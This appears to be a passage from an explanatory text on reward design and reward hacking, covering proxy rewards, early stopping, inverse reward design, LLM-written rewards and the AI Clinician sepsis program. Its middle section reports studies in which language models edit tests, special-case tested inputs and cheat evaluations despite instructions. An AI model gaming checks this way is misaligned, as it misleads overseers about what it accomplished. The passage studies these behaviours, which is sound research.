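Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. Suppose the proxy reward gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward always adds at least one of the two rewarded rooms and drops at most the kitchen. The owner is never worse off, so this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone, worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

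The proxy was safe for eight policies, but it becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days out of ten, averages 0.9 a day on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 a day on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The attic policy therefore scores higher than the kitchen policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The main theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, Markov rewards, and a set of policies in which at least one policy stays in the set under every small change to its action probabilities. If neither of two rewards gives every policy in the set the same return, the pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all the policies identically. This holds for any transition probabilities.

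This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards rank policies differently without ever reversing a pair, then some pair of policies must tie under one reward and differ under the other. A small change to one policy, such as going from ten days to nine in the attic, can break the tie in favor of the policy that the other reward ranks lower, without closing the gap under that other reward.

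Keeping only policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, because small changes are still possible within either set. A finite set of policies usually doesn't allow such changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward or giving every policy the same return. This result covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite. But it doesn't guarantee that such a proxy is easier to write than the true reward.

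Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. No learner would find that policy by optimizing for clean dishes, so a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and counts training on the proxy as hacking only if the resulting policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Whether a policy counts as hacking therefore depends on the base policy. Emptying the bin removes 50 g of dust, which is hacking if the base policy is sweeping in rows (95 g) but an improvement if it is wandering at random (40 g).

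### Why performance can rise before it falls

Researchers often connect reward hacking with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward may first rise and then fall as the learner optimizes a slightly wrong one.

Suppose the cleaning robot chooses only the probability of cleaning the bedroom and the probability of cleaning the attic. Cleaning the bedroom is worth 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic is worth 0.3 under the proxy but −0.3 under the true reward, because the robot knocks over stored boxes. Every policy is a point in a square, with the two probabilities as its coordinates. Training starts in the middle of the square and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so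 the attic probability rises 0.3 times as fast as the bedroom probability.

| Stage | Bedroom | Attic | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Bedroom reaches its limit | 100% | 65% | 1.195 | 0.805 |
| End of training | 100% | 100% | 1.30 | 0.70 |

The directions of the two rewards differ by 33°, so at first both returns rise. Once the bedroom is at 100%, the robot can gain proxy reward only by cleaning the attic more, which lowers the true return. In a larger problem, each coordinate is the discounted number of times the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. The possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and training can turn in a harmful direction each time it reaches another face.

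This picture also suggests when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, training should end as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. In the example, this length is $\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2} = 1.04$, and the limit for 33° is 0.57. The first stretch gains 1.04 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge of the square, the gain drops to 0.3, so training stops with the true return at its peak of 0.805.

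The rule can lose return because it is designed to protect against every true reward within the angle. If the attic really were worth 0.3, stopping there would give up 8% of the possible return. The designer also has to know the angle. If they guessed 10°, the limit would be 0.18, and training would continue past the peak.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule on grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes, using proxies that mixed the true reward with another random reward. Without early stopping, the true reward dropped after a peak in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because most experiments had no drop to prevent, a designer who always used the rule would often give up reward unnecessarily. That may be worthwhile where a single failure would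 do serious harm. The 19.3% figure also may not hold for designers' mistakes, which are probably not random like the errors tested.

### Language models scored on automatic tests

Developers now use reinforcement learning to make large language models better at programming. The model writes code for a task and receives a reward if the code passes a set of tests. The tests check only some cases, so they are a proxy for correct code. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from the data used to train one such model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct solution in a case that the task described.

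In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily models exploit tests. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and made the tests contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flaw, so a model that passes must have broken these rules.

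When one result was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short programming problems. When the tests in the large projects conflicted, it passed 54%. The models edited the tests, wrote special code for the tested cases, or interfered with how the tests compared results.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. On the short problems with conflicting tests, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the large projects, letting GPT-5 hand a flawed task to a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks honestly. These figures don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

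They also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, comes closer by comparing two related models, though only one such pair. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models, first on synthetic examples and then by reinforcement learning on a number puzzle with a flawed test. One model's hacking rate on a separate set of programming tasks rose from 4% to 41%, and those tasks required different kinds of exploits from the puzzle. This is stronger evidence that training can teach a general habit of hacking, at least in small models.

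Closing the loopholes helps, but models may keep looking for them. Thaman found that simple protections cut exploits by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested leading models where the answer could not leak, and nearly all of them still searched for an existing solution, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers. Difficulty probably also contributes, since Thaman's best-behaved models exploited more flaws when the tasks got harder.

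It is less clear whether more capable language models hack more. Zhong and colleagues found higher rates in more capable models overall, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview hacked on 37.5% of impossible programming tasks and the earlier Opus 4.6 on 45%. *SpecBench* (2026) compared scores on visible and hidden tests and found a smaller gap for stronger models. But Anthropic reports that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

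These findings don't contradict Pan and colleagues, who changed one aspect of capability at a time and kept the reward the same. Besides capability, two released language models differ in their training data, rewards and developers' efforts to prevent hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons.

Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depends on how it scores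 those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

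### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another response to a wrong reward is to stop the learner from taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment where they tested it. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxy rewards that lead to good behaviour there.

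They describe a reward by its weights $w$ on features of the robot's path, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts that the robot produces in training when it follows them. If the true weights are $w$, the probability that the designer would have written $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

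A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w$ after the robot sees $\tilde w$.

Suppose a designer gives grass a weight of −1 but could have chosen +1. In training, −1 leads to a path without grass, while +1 leads to an equally long path with four grass squares. With $\beta = 1$, the designer would choose −1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%, if grass really is bad, and 2% if it is good. If the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, it is now 98% sure that grass is bad.

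The designer never thought of lava, so its weight in the reward is 0. The training map had no lava, so every possible weight would have led to the same path, and the robot learns nothing about lava's true weight. Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. At a later site, a shortcut over one lava square saves three steps worth 1 each. The shortcut is better by 3 under the reward as written, and also on average over the three possible weights. In the worst case it is worth 3 − 10 = −7, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a limitation of this approach, which is that the robot would also go around a square of gold worth 10 if the training map had no gold.

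In their simulations, this robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had never been trained on lava. The results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the planning method that had done best on similar tasks.

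The method's assumption about designers is its weakest part. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, 17% of the rewards fell short of the correct one even in the easy layouts. CoastRunners is a harder case because the boat went wrong on the same course where it trained. If the researchers had applied the method to the game's score without first watching the boat, the method would have counted circling in the lagoon as evidence of what they wanted.

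*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states a further assumption, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described teams that discovered some of their aims only after training had begun. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) adds that people may write a wrong reward because they misunderstand what the machine can do. The formula above uses the designer's expectations about the robot's behaviour, so the inference goes wrong if the robot assumes different ones. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. For example, if the features were the colours of the squares, there might be no weighted sum of them that separates lava from safe ground.

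*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting them write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method then combines these rewards, treating each as a separate piece of evidence. The designer doesn't need to write one formula that works everywhere, but each reward still has to produce good behaviour in the environment it was written for.

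## Can people's judgements or language models supply a better reward?

People often find it easier to recognize good behaviour than to write a formula for it. Anyone watching the boat in CoastRunners could tell that it wasn't racing. A designer can therefore show people pairs of results, ask which is better, and have a program fit a reward to their answers. Language models can do some of this work, either by answering the questions or by writing the reward code.

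### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose a list of totals $\Phi$ describes each run of a task, such as the energy used and the degrees by which the water missed its target. The return is a weighted sum $w \cdot \Phi$, and the weights $w$ are unknown. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe the standard way to connect these weights to people's answers, the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2:

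$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \Phi_1 - w \cdot \Phi_2)}}$$

If the two returns are equal, the probability is 50%. The larger the difference, the closer the probability gets to 0 or 1.

Take two runs of the simulated hot-water tank. One heats for the last 17 steps, uses 3.23 kWh and reaches 60.0 °C. The other heats for 14 steps, uses 2.66 kWh and ends 5.1 °C short. Let each kilowatt-hour cost 1 and each missing degree cost an unknown amount $b$, so the returns are −3.23 and −2.66 − 5.1$b$. With $b$ = 0.2, the hot run is ahead by 0.45, and the model predicts that 61% of people will prefer it. If nine people out of ten actually do, the program raises $b$ until the prediction is 90%. That takes a difference of ln 9 = 2.2:

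$$5.1\,b - 0.57 = 2.2, \qquad b = 0.54$$

With many comparisons, no set of weights will match every percentage, so the program looks for the weights that make the answers as a whole most probable. A learner then trains on the fitted reward. Usually, people then compare runs from the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

The fitted reward is still a proxy. A reward that gives 0.54 for every degree of final temperature, with no upper limit, fits the same ten answers equally well, because neither run went above 60 °C. Under that reward, the best policy heats for the last 51 of the 60 steps and delivers water at 88 °C. People would reject such a run if they saw it, but it has to be produced before they can judge it.

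The formula also treats disagreement as random error. If the tenth person showers at the gym and really prefers the cheaper run, the formula still counts that answer as an error. The size of $b$ depends entirely on this supposed error. If all ten people had chosen the hot run, the fit would have increased $b$ without limit, so the program would have needed some other way to keep it finite.

### Structured help for designers

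Comparisons can set the weights, but someone still has to choose what they apply to. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure that starts earlier, with a description of the task in ordinary language.

The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" both lead to "minimize cost", and "avoid traffic" leads to "minimize time". For each fundamental objective, the designer then finds something measurable, such as the trip's duration in seconds or its cost in dollars. Shi and Knox call these *outcome variables*.

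Designers usually care about too many variables to measure them all, and some of the variables cause others. The procedure therefore picks the cheapest set that covers everything the designer cares about. A variable is covered if it is in the set, or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose harsh braking and rough roads are the only causes of passengers' discomfort. A passenger survey costs 5, a brake sensor 1 and a road sensor 2. The two sensors cover discomfort for 3, so the procedure chooses them. If the road sensor cost 6, the procedure would choose the survey. A standard algorithm for network flows finds the cheapest set even when there are many variables and causal links.

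Replacing an effect with its causes means that an empty taxi would now lose reward for harsh braking that disturbs nobody. In their earlier checks on driving rewards, Knox and colleagues treat it as a fault when a reward depends on driving style, and this replacement can reintroduce that fault.

Preference questions then narrow down the weights. If the reward depends only on time and money, the unknown is how much an hour is worth to the person. Suppose the answer lies between €0 and €64. The first question is whether the person would pay €32 to save an hour, and the reply rules out half the range. After six such questions, the range is €1 wide. With more variables, each answer rules out part of the region of possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

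Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict one another, because the program asks only about values that earlier answers haven't ruled out. But this also means that the program can't detect a mistaken answer. If an hour is really worth €20 and the person wrongly says yes to €32, the range becomes €32 to €64. Every later answer is then no, and the program settles close to €32. The paper illustrates the procedure with driving and reports no experiments.

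Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a related method in which the runs people compare don't have to come from the real system or a simulator. One language model plays a stakeholder, and another interviews it to produce a short list of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The program then invents runs by drawing a total for each feature from a plausible range. It looks for two runs that differ in at most two features and on which the candidate rewards disagree most. A labeller picks the better run, and the program updates the weights.

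The tests used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, with two different true rewards for each. The score measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In one set of tests, a language model chose between the invented runs after reading a realistic description of the goal. For insulin with health risk as the goal, the resulting reward scored 0.85, while a reward that a model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. Direct writing did no better (0.21) with a much more detailed description based on the true reward's code. The comparison method did worse than direct writing on one of the two traffic goals, though, and both methods scored about 0.95 on the other.

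No people took part. In the other set of tests, a simulated labeller answered 1,000 or 2,000 questions, far more than most people would answer. The researchers fitted that labeller to the same 500 runs they used for scoring, which may have made those results too favourable.

They did not train any policies on the learned rewards, so the scores don't show whether a learner would exploit weaknesses in those rewards. The 500 runs all came from policies at different stages of training on the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that a positive correlation doesn't rule out hacking.

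### Language models that write reward code

Other systems let a language model write the whole reward function and judge it by the policy it produces. Satinder Singh and colleagues had described reward design as a search of this kind in 2009:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training on reward $R$ produces, and $F$ is a score for how well that policy does what the designer wants. The best reward is the one whose policy gets the highest score, whatever the reward looks like.

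Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made a language model the search engine. It works in rounds:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each of them.
3. The program scores every policy with the task's own measure of success and keeps the reward that produced the best one.
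4. The model receives the score, along with figures on how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes revised versions.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round in which a robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The best led to a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst led to one that never pressed it. This is the same trial and error people use when writing rewards by hand, but with eight rewards tried at a time and a fixed rule for choosing between them.

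The fixed rule can miss what a person would notice. In a task where a humanoid robot should push a package to a target, Eureka's robot threw the package, and the success measure still counted the delivery as a success. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as a judge. It splits the instruction into subtasks, scores videos of each policy on every subtask, and explains what went wrong. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round.

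In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its chest against the box. The box moved, but the judge gave the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" only 0.5 out of 1. The model then rewrote the reward so that the term for moving the box was multiplied by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals. That term is zero if either hand is off the box. Isaac Sim's documentation recommends the same kind of multiplication.

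After an early round, the robot already delivered the package every time, but its behaviour scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. By the last round, the score had risen to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The table gives averages over all 16 tasks, 12 with a tabletop robot arm and four with a humanoid.

| Source of the reward | Arm: follows instruction | Arm: succeeds | Humanoid: follows instruction | Humanoid: succeeds |
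|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Both systems did better than the rewards people had written for these benchmarks. The difference between the two systems is less certain, because the scores for following instructions came from another model that watched videos, GPT-4.1. A system that searches for rewards that score well with one video judge has an advantage when a second video judge grades it, especially if both overlook the same things. A panel of people would have been a better test. Lee and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately on two tasks, and the video analysis accounted for most of the gain in following instructions.

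An instruction may specify the order of subtasks as well as how to do each one. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two rewards for a learner that works in subtasks. The upper reward depends on the situation, the previous subtask and the next one, so it can favour washing the dishes before mopping the floor. The lower reward depends on the situation, the current subtask and the action, so it can favour slow movements while a robot puts away knives.

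Qian and colleagues prove that this pair can express more than a single reward for states and actions can. This is because the rewards can depend on more information, much as they could when the coffee robot's state included whether it had coffee. Of the earlier subtasks, the upper reward can depend only on the most recent one, so if the robot has to water the plants between the dishes and the floor, the state must record that the dishes are done.

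### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at what goes wrong in small grid worlds where a player has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The game rewards only the finish, so the model's job was to add rewards along the way. They found two common faults:

- **Too much reward for ordinary steps.** One function paid 0.02 for every step forward, so 50 steps were worth 1. The player learned to walk in circles and finished about 5% of the time.
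- **Misreading the simulator.** The model confused the numbers that stand for actions, or used information that the simulator didn't provide.

To address this, they trained briefly on each reward, checked the results for typical faults, and sent the model a warning along with its old code. The table shows how often the player succeeded at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Written by people |
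|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two tasks, the learner did best with the game's own reward unchanged. A language model asked for a reward will write one even when the learner would do better without it.

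The large gains in the top two rows may not come from feedback alone, because the revision prompts also gave better instructions. They included a list of common faults that the prompt for the first attempt lacked. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the specific warnings and sent only the success rate and average reward, success on the corridor task fell from 86.7% to 11.5%. Restoring only the list raised it to 70.7%.

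They then added the same list and a full description of the simulator to the prompt for the first attempt, and compared the result with the revised version for three language models on two tasks. The differences ranged from 5.6 points worse to 15.7 points better, and none was statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons. With ten runs for each, a moderate benefit from revision could easily have gone undetected, so the experiment doesn't show that revision is useless. It does suggest that a designer should improve the first prompt before running several rounds of training.

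### BIRD: six methods under the same conditions

Most papers on these systems use their own language model, training method and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark designed to fix this. BIRD rebuilds the published methods from interchangeable parts, so methods that share a design choice use the same code for it.

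The researchers compared six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, including opening drawers, walking, and feeding or scratching a patient. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods each tried eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, training 40 policies in total. The sixth, CARD, wrote one candidate at a time and used about a tenth as much training.

REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines their members, did best in three of the four sets of tasks, but the Reward Design Agent beat it on the humanoid tasks. No other method consistently beat another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than you would expect from its small share of the training.

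The researchers also switched 30 design choices on and off in three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Judge each reward by the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under that reward, instead of by the final policy.
- Send the language model a summary of the results.
- Choose between rewards by whether their policies succeed at the task.
- Let the model see the last four turns of the exchange.

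The other 26 choices include several that sound helpful, such as tips on reward design, the simulator's source code, a breakdown of the task into subtasks, and asking the video judge several times. Some may help in particular tasks, as subtasks did in Lee and colleagues' own test, where they raised the success rate. With 30 comparisons and 95% intervals, about one choice would look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be luck. The researchers had also picked the 30 by hand from more than 300 possible settings.

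The researchers then tried 24 combinations on four tasks and built a new method by adding five simple choices to the Reward Design Agent. This method and a variant that ranks rewards by a numerical score took the top two places overall. Both kept those places when the researchers excluded every task used during development, so tuning to those tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

In a test of Eureka with 16 candidates, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising them over several rounds on seven of ten tasks. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to those supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers measured this distance in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, and on the robot-arm tasks it grew slightly over five rounds for every method they measured. A reward's closeness to the benchmark's reward had almost no relation to how well its policy performed. The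 search finds rewards that are useful for training, but they may not describe the goal well.

### When people watched the policies

To find out what the scores meant, two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

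| Tasks | Correlation between completion ratings and benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Robot arm at a table | 0.78 |
| Simple moving bodies | 0.57 |
| Care of a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

In the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. The raters were much stricter than the benchmark with the humanoid. The benchmark's *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with the task, gives credit for an upright posture and a forward speed of 1 m/s, but the raters wanted to see walking.

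Of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs. To check that this wasn't an oddity of training, the researchers programmed robots by hand to hop while facing backwards and to rock on the spot. Both movements earned comparable rewards.

The nine policies show that a policy can satisfy this reference reward without walking or crawling as a person would. They don't show that higher scores make movement less natural, because the raters gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of their 73 ratings of humanoids, whatever the reward. The problem was less common across all the tasks, where 11 of the 75 clips with high ratings for completion looked very unnatural.

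In the most worrying case, from the care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force. That is about the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general find natural. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less on naturalness (0.54). However, the force on the arm does not depend on their ratings because it was measured, and few people would call the flailing humanoids good walkers.

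The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion from the videos. On low-scoring policies, it was about as close to the benchmark as the human raters were. On high-scoring policies, its average error nearly doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets a less reliable signal as its policies improve. The model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the result, whereas people noticed the problem and had the videos made again.

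### What automation leaves to people

Given a score $F$, these systems are good at finding a reward $R$ that raises it. They can easily try 40 rewards, catch coding errors before training, and often produce a better reward than one written by hand. This saves considerable work for a designer who knows how to recognize success but not how to reward progress towards it.

The systems need $F$ to be supplied, and they can go wrong when it is missing. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they moved from grid worlds to simulated running. Their program warned the language model of reward hacking whenever the reward was high and the success rate low. The running tasks had no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and sent the warning in every round. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. On a one-legged hopper, the revised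 rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the simulator's original reward after the same number of training episodes.

A language model can also supply $F$, as the video judge does, but it works from an instruction that a person wrote. The package robot learned to use both hands because the instruction included contact and pushing. If the instruction had been only to get the package to the target, the judge would have had no basis for rating a throw worse than a push.

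For the scratching task, the benchmark already included a better definition of success, a reward for patients' preferences. The policy that crushed the arm scored badly on it. None of the compared methods used that reward to choose between candidates. The researchers, not the language model, made that decision when they set up the search.

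## What happened when both choices were made for patients with sepsis?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that happens when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. It contributes to about one in five deaths worldwide. Blood pressure often falls, so doctors in intensive care give fluids through a vein and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise the pressure almost immediately. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. Doctors adjust both treatments many times over several days without an agreed best strategy, and they may not learn for weeks whether the patient survives.

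Reinforcement learning is meant for decisions like these, but no hospital would let an untrained program experiment on patients. In 2018, a team led by researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that learned from the records of past patients instead.

### The design of the AI Clinician

The records covered 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital, with up to 72 hours of data for each.

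| Part of the problem | The designers' choice |
|---|---|
| Time step | Four hours |
| State | One of 750 cells, from clustering 48 measurements such as vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received |
| Actions | Five levels of fluid times five levels of vasopressor, or 25 combinations |
| Reward | 100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not, and 0 at every earlier step |
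| Discount factor | 0.99 |

Each treatment has five levels. One means no treatment, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The designers used the share of times an action led from one cell to another as the transition probability. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the program could recommend only what doctors did fairly often.

Because the probabilities were fixed, the program could calculate a policy without trial and error. It used *policy iteration*, which starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every cell under that policy, and switches each cell to its best action. It repeats the last two steps until no action changes. The final policy is the best one for the 750-cell model, but it may not be the best one for patients.

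The designers built 500 versions from different random clusterings and kept the one whose performance looked most reliably good on held-out patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome. The program recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. The estimated value was 84.5 for the program's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' policy.

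These values can be turned into death rates. An average record has about 14 steps, and $0.99^{14} = 0.87$, so if a share $m$ of patients die, the value is roughly

$$0.87 \times \big[100\,(1-m) - 100\,m\big] = 87\,(1-2m)$$

This gives a death rate of 17% for the doctors, close to the actual rate of 16.4%, and about 1% for the program. Even with no discounting, a value of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 8% of patients died. Either figure would be an extraordinary improvement in a field where new treatments had repeatedly failed to reduce deaths.

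### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Nobody had treated a patient according to the program, so the 84.5 is an estimate from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. The designers used *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have recommended. If patient $n$ has return $R_n$, the weight and the estimate are

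$$w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_n w_n R_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The top of each fraction is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, one disagreement reduces the patient's weight to zero. To avoid this, the designers tested a version that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. Even then, one disagreement makes the weight 0.99 / (0.01/24) = 2,376 times smaller than a match would, if doctors chose the two actions equally often.

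Few patients are treated as a policy recommends at every step. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including some of the AI Clinician's designers, built a similar program from the same database, also with 750 cells. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had any weight in the estimate of a policy's value, and their records lasted 3.7 steps instead of the usual 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. These policies lacked the 1% allowance, so the count doesn't apply directly to the AI Clinician, but the AI Clinician's estimate must also have depended mostly on patients whose treatment differed from its recommendations at only a few steps.

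### Why giving no drugs scored well

In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 versions in the original paper. They took this as a sign of a fault in the model or in how the designers evaluated it.

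In an invented example of how this can happen, a cell contains 80 patients with mild illness and 20 with severe illness. The measurements don't separate the two groups, but the doctors can tell them apart at the bedside.

| Patients | Received drugs | Of these, died | Received none | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mild | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| 20 severe | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the doctors' treatment, 12 out of 100 patients die, which gives a value of 88 − 12 = 76 without discounting. Importance sampling estimates the value of the no-drug policy from the 60 patients who received no drugs. Of these, 5% died, so the estimate is 95 − 5 = 90 per 100 patients. But if 70% of the severe patients would die without drugs, then 4 + 14 = 18 patients would die if no one received them, and the true value would be 64.

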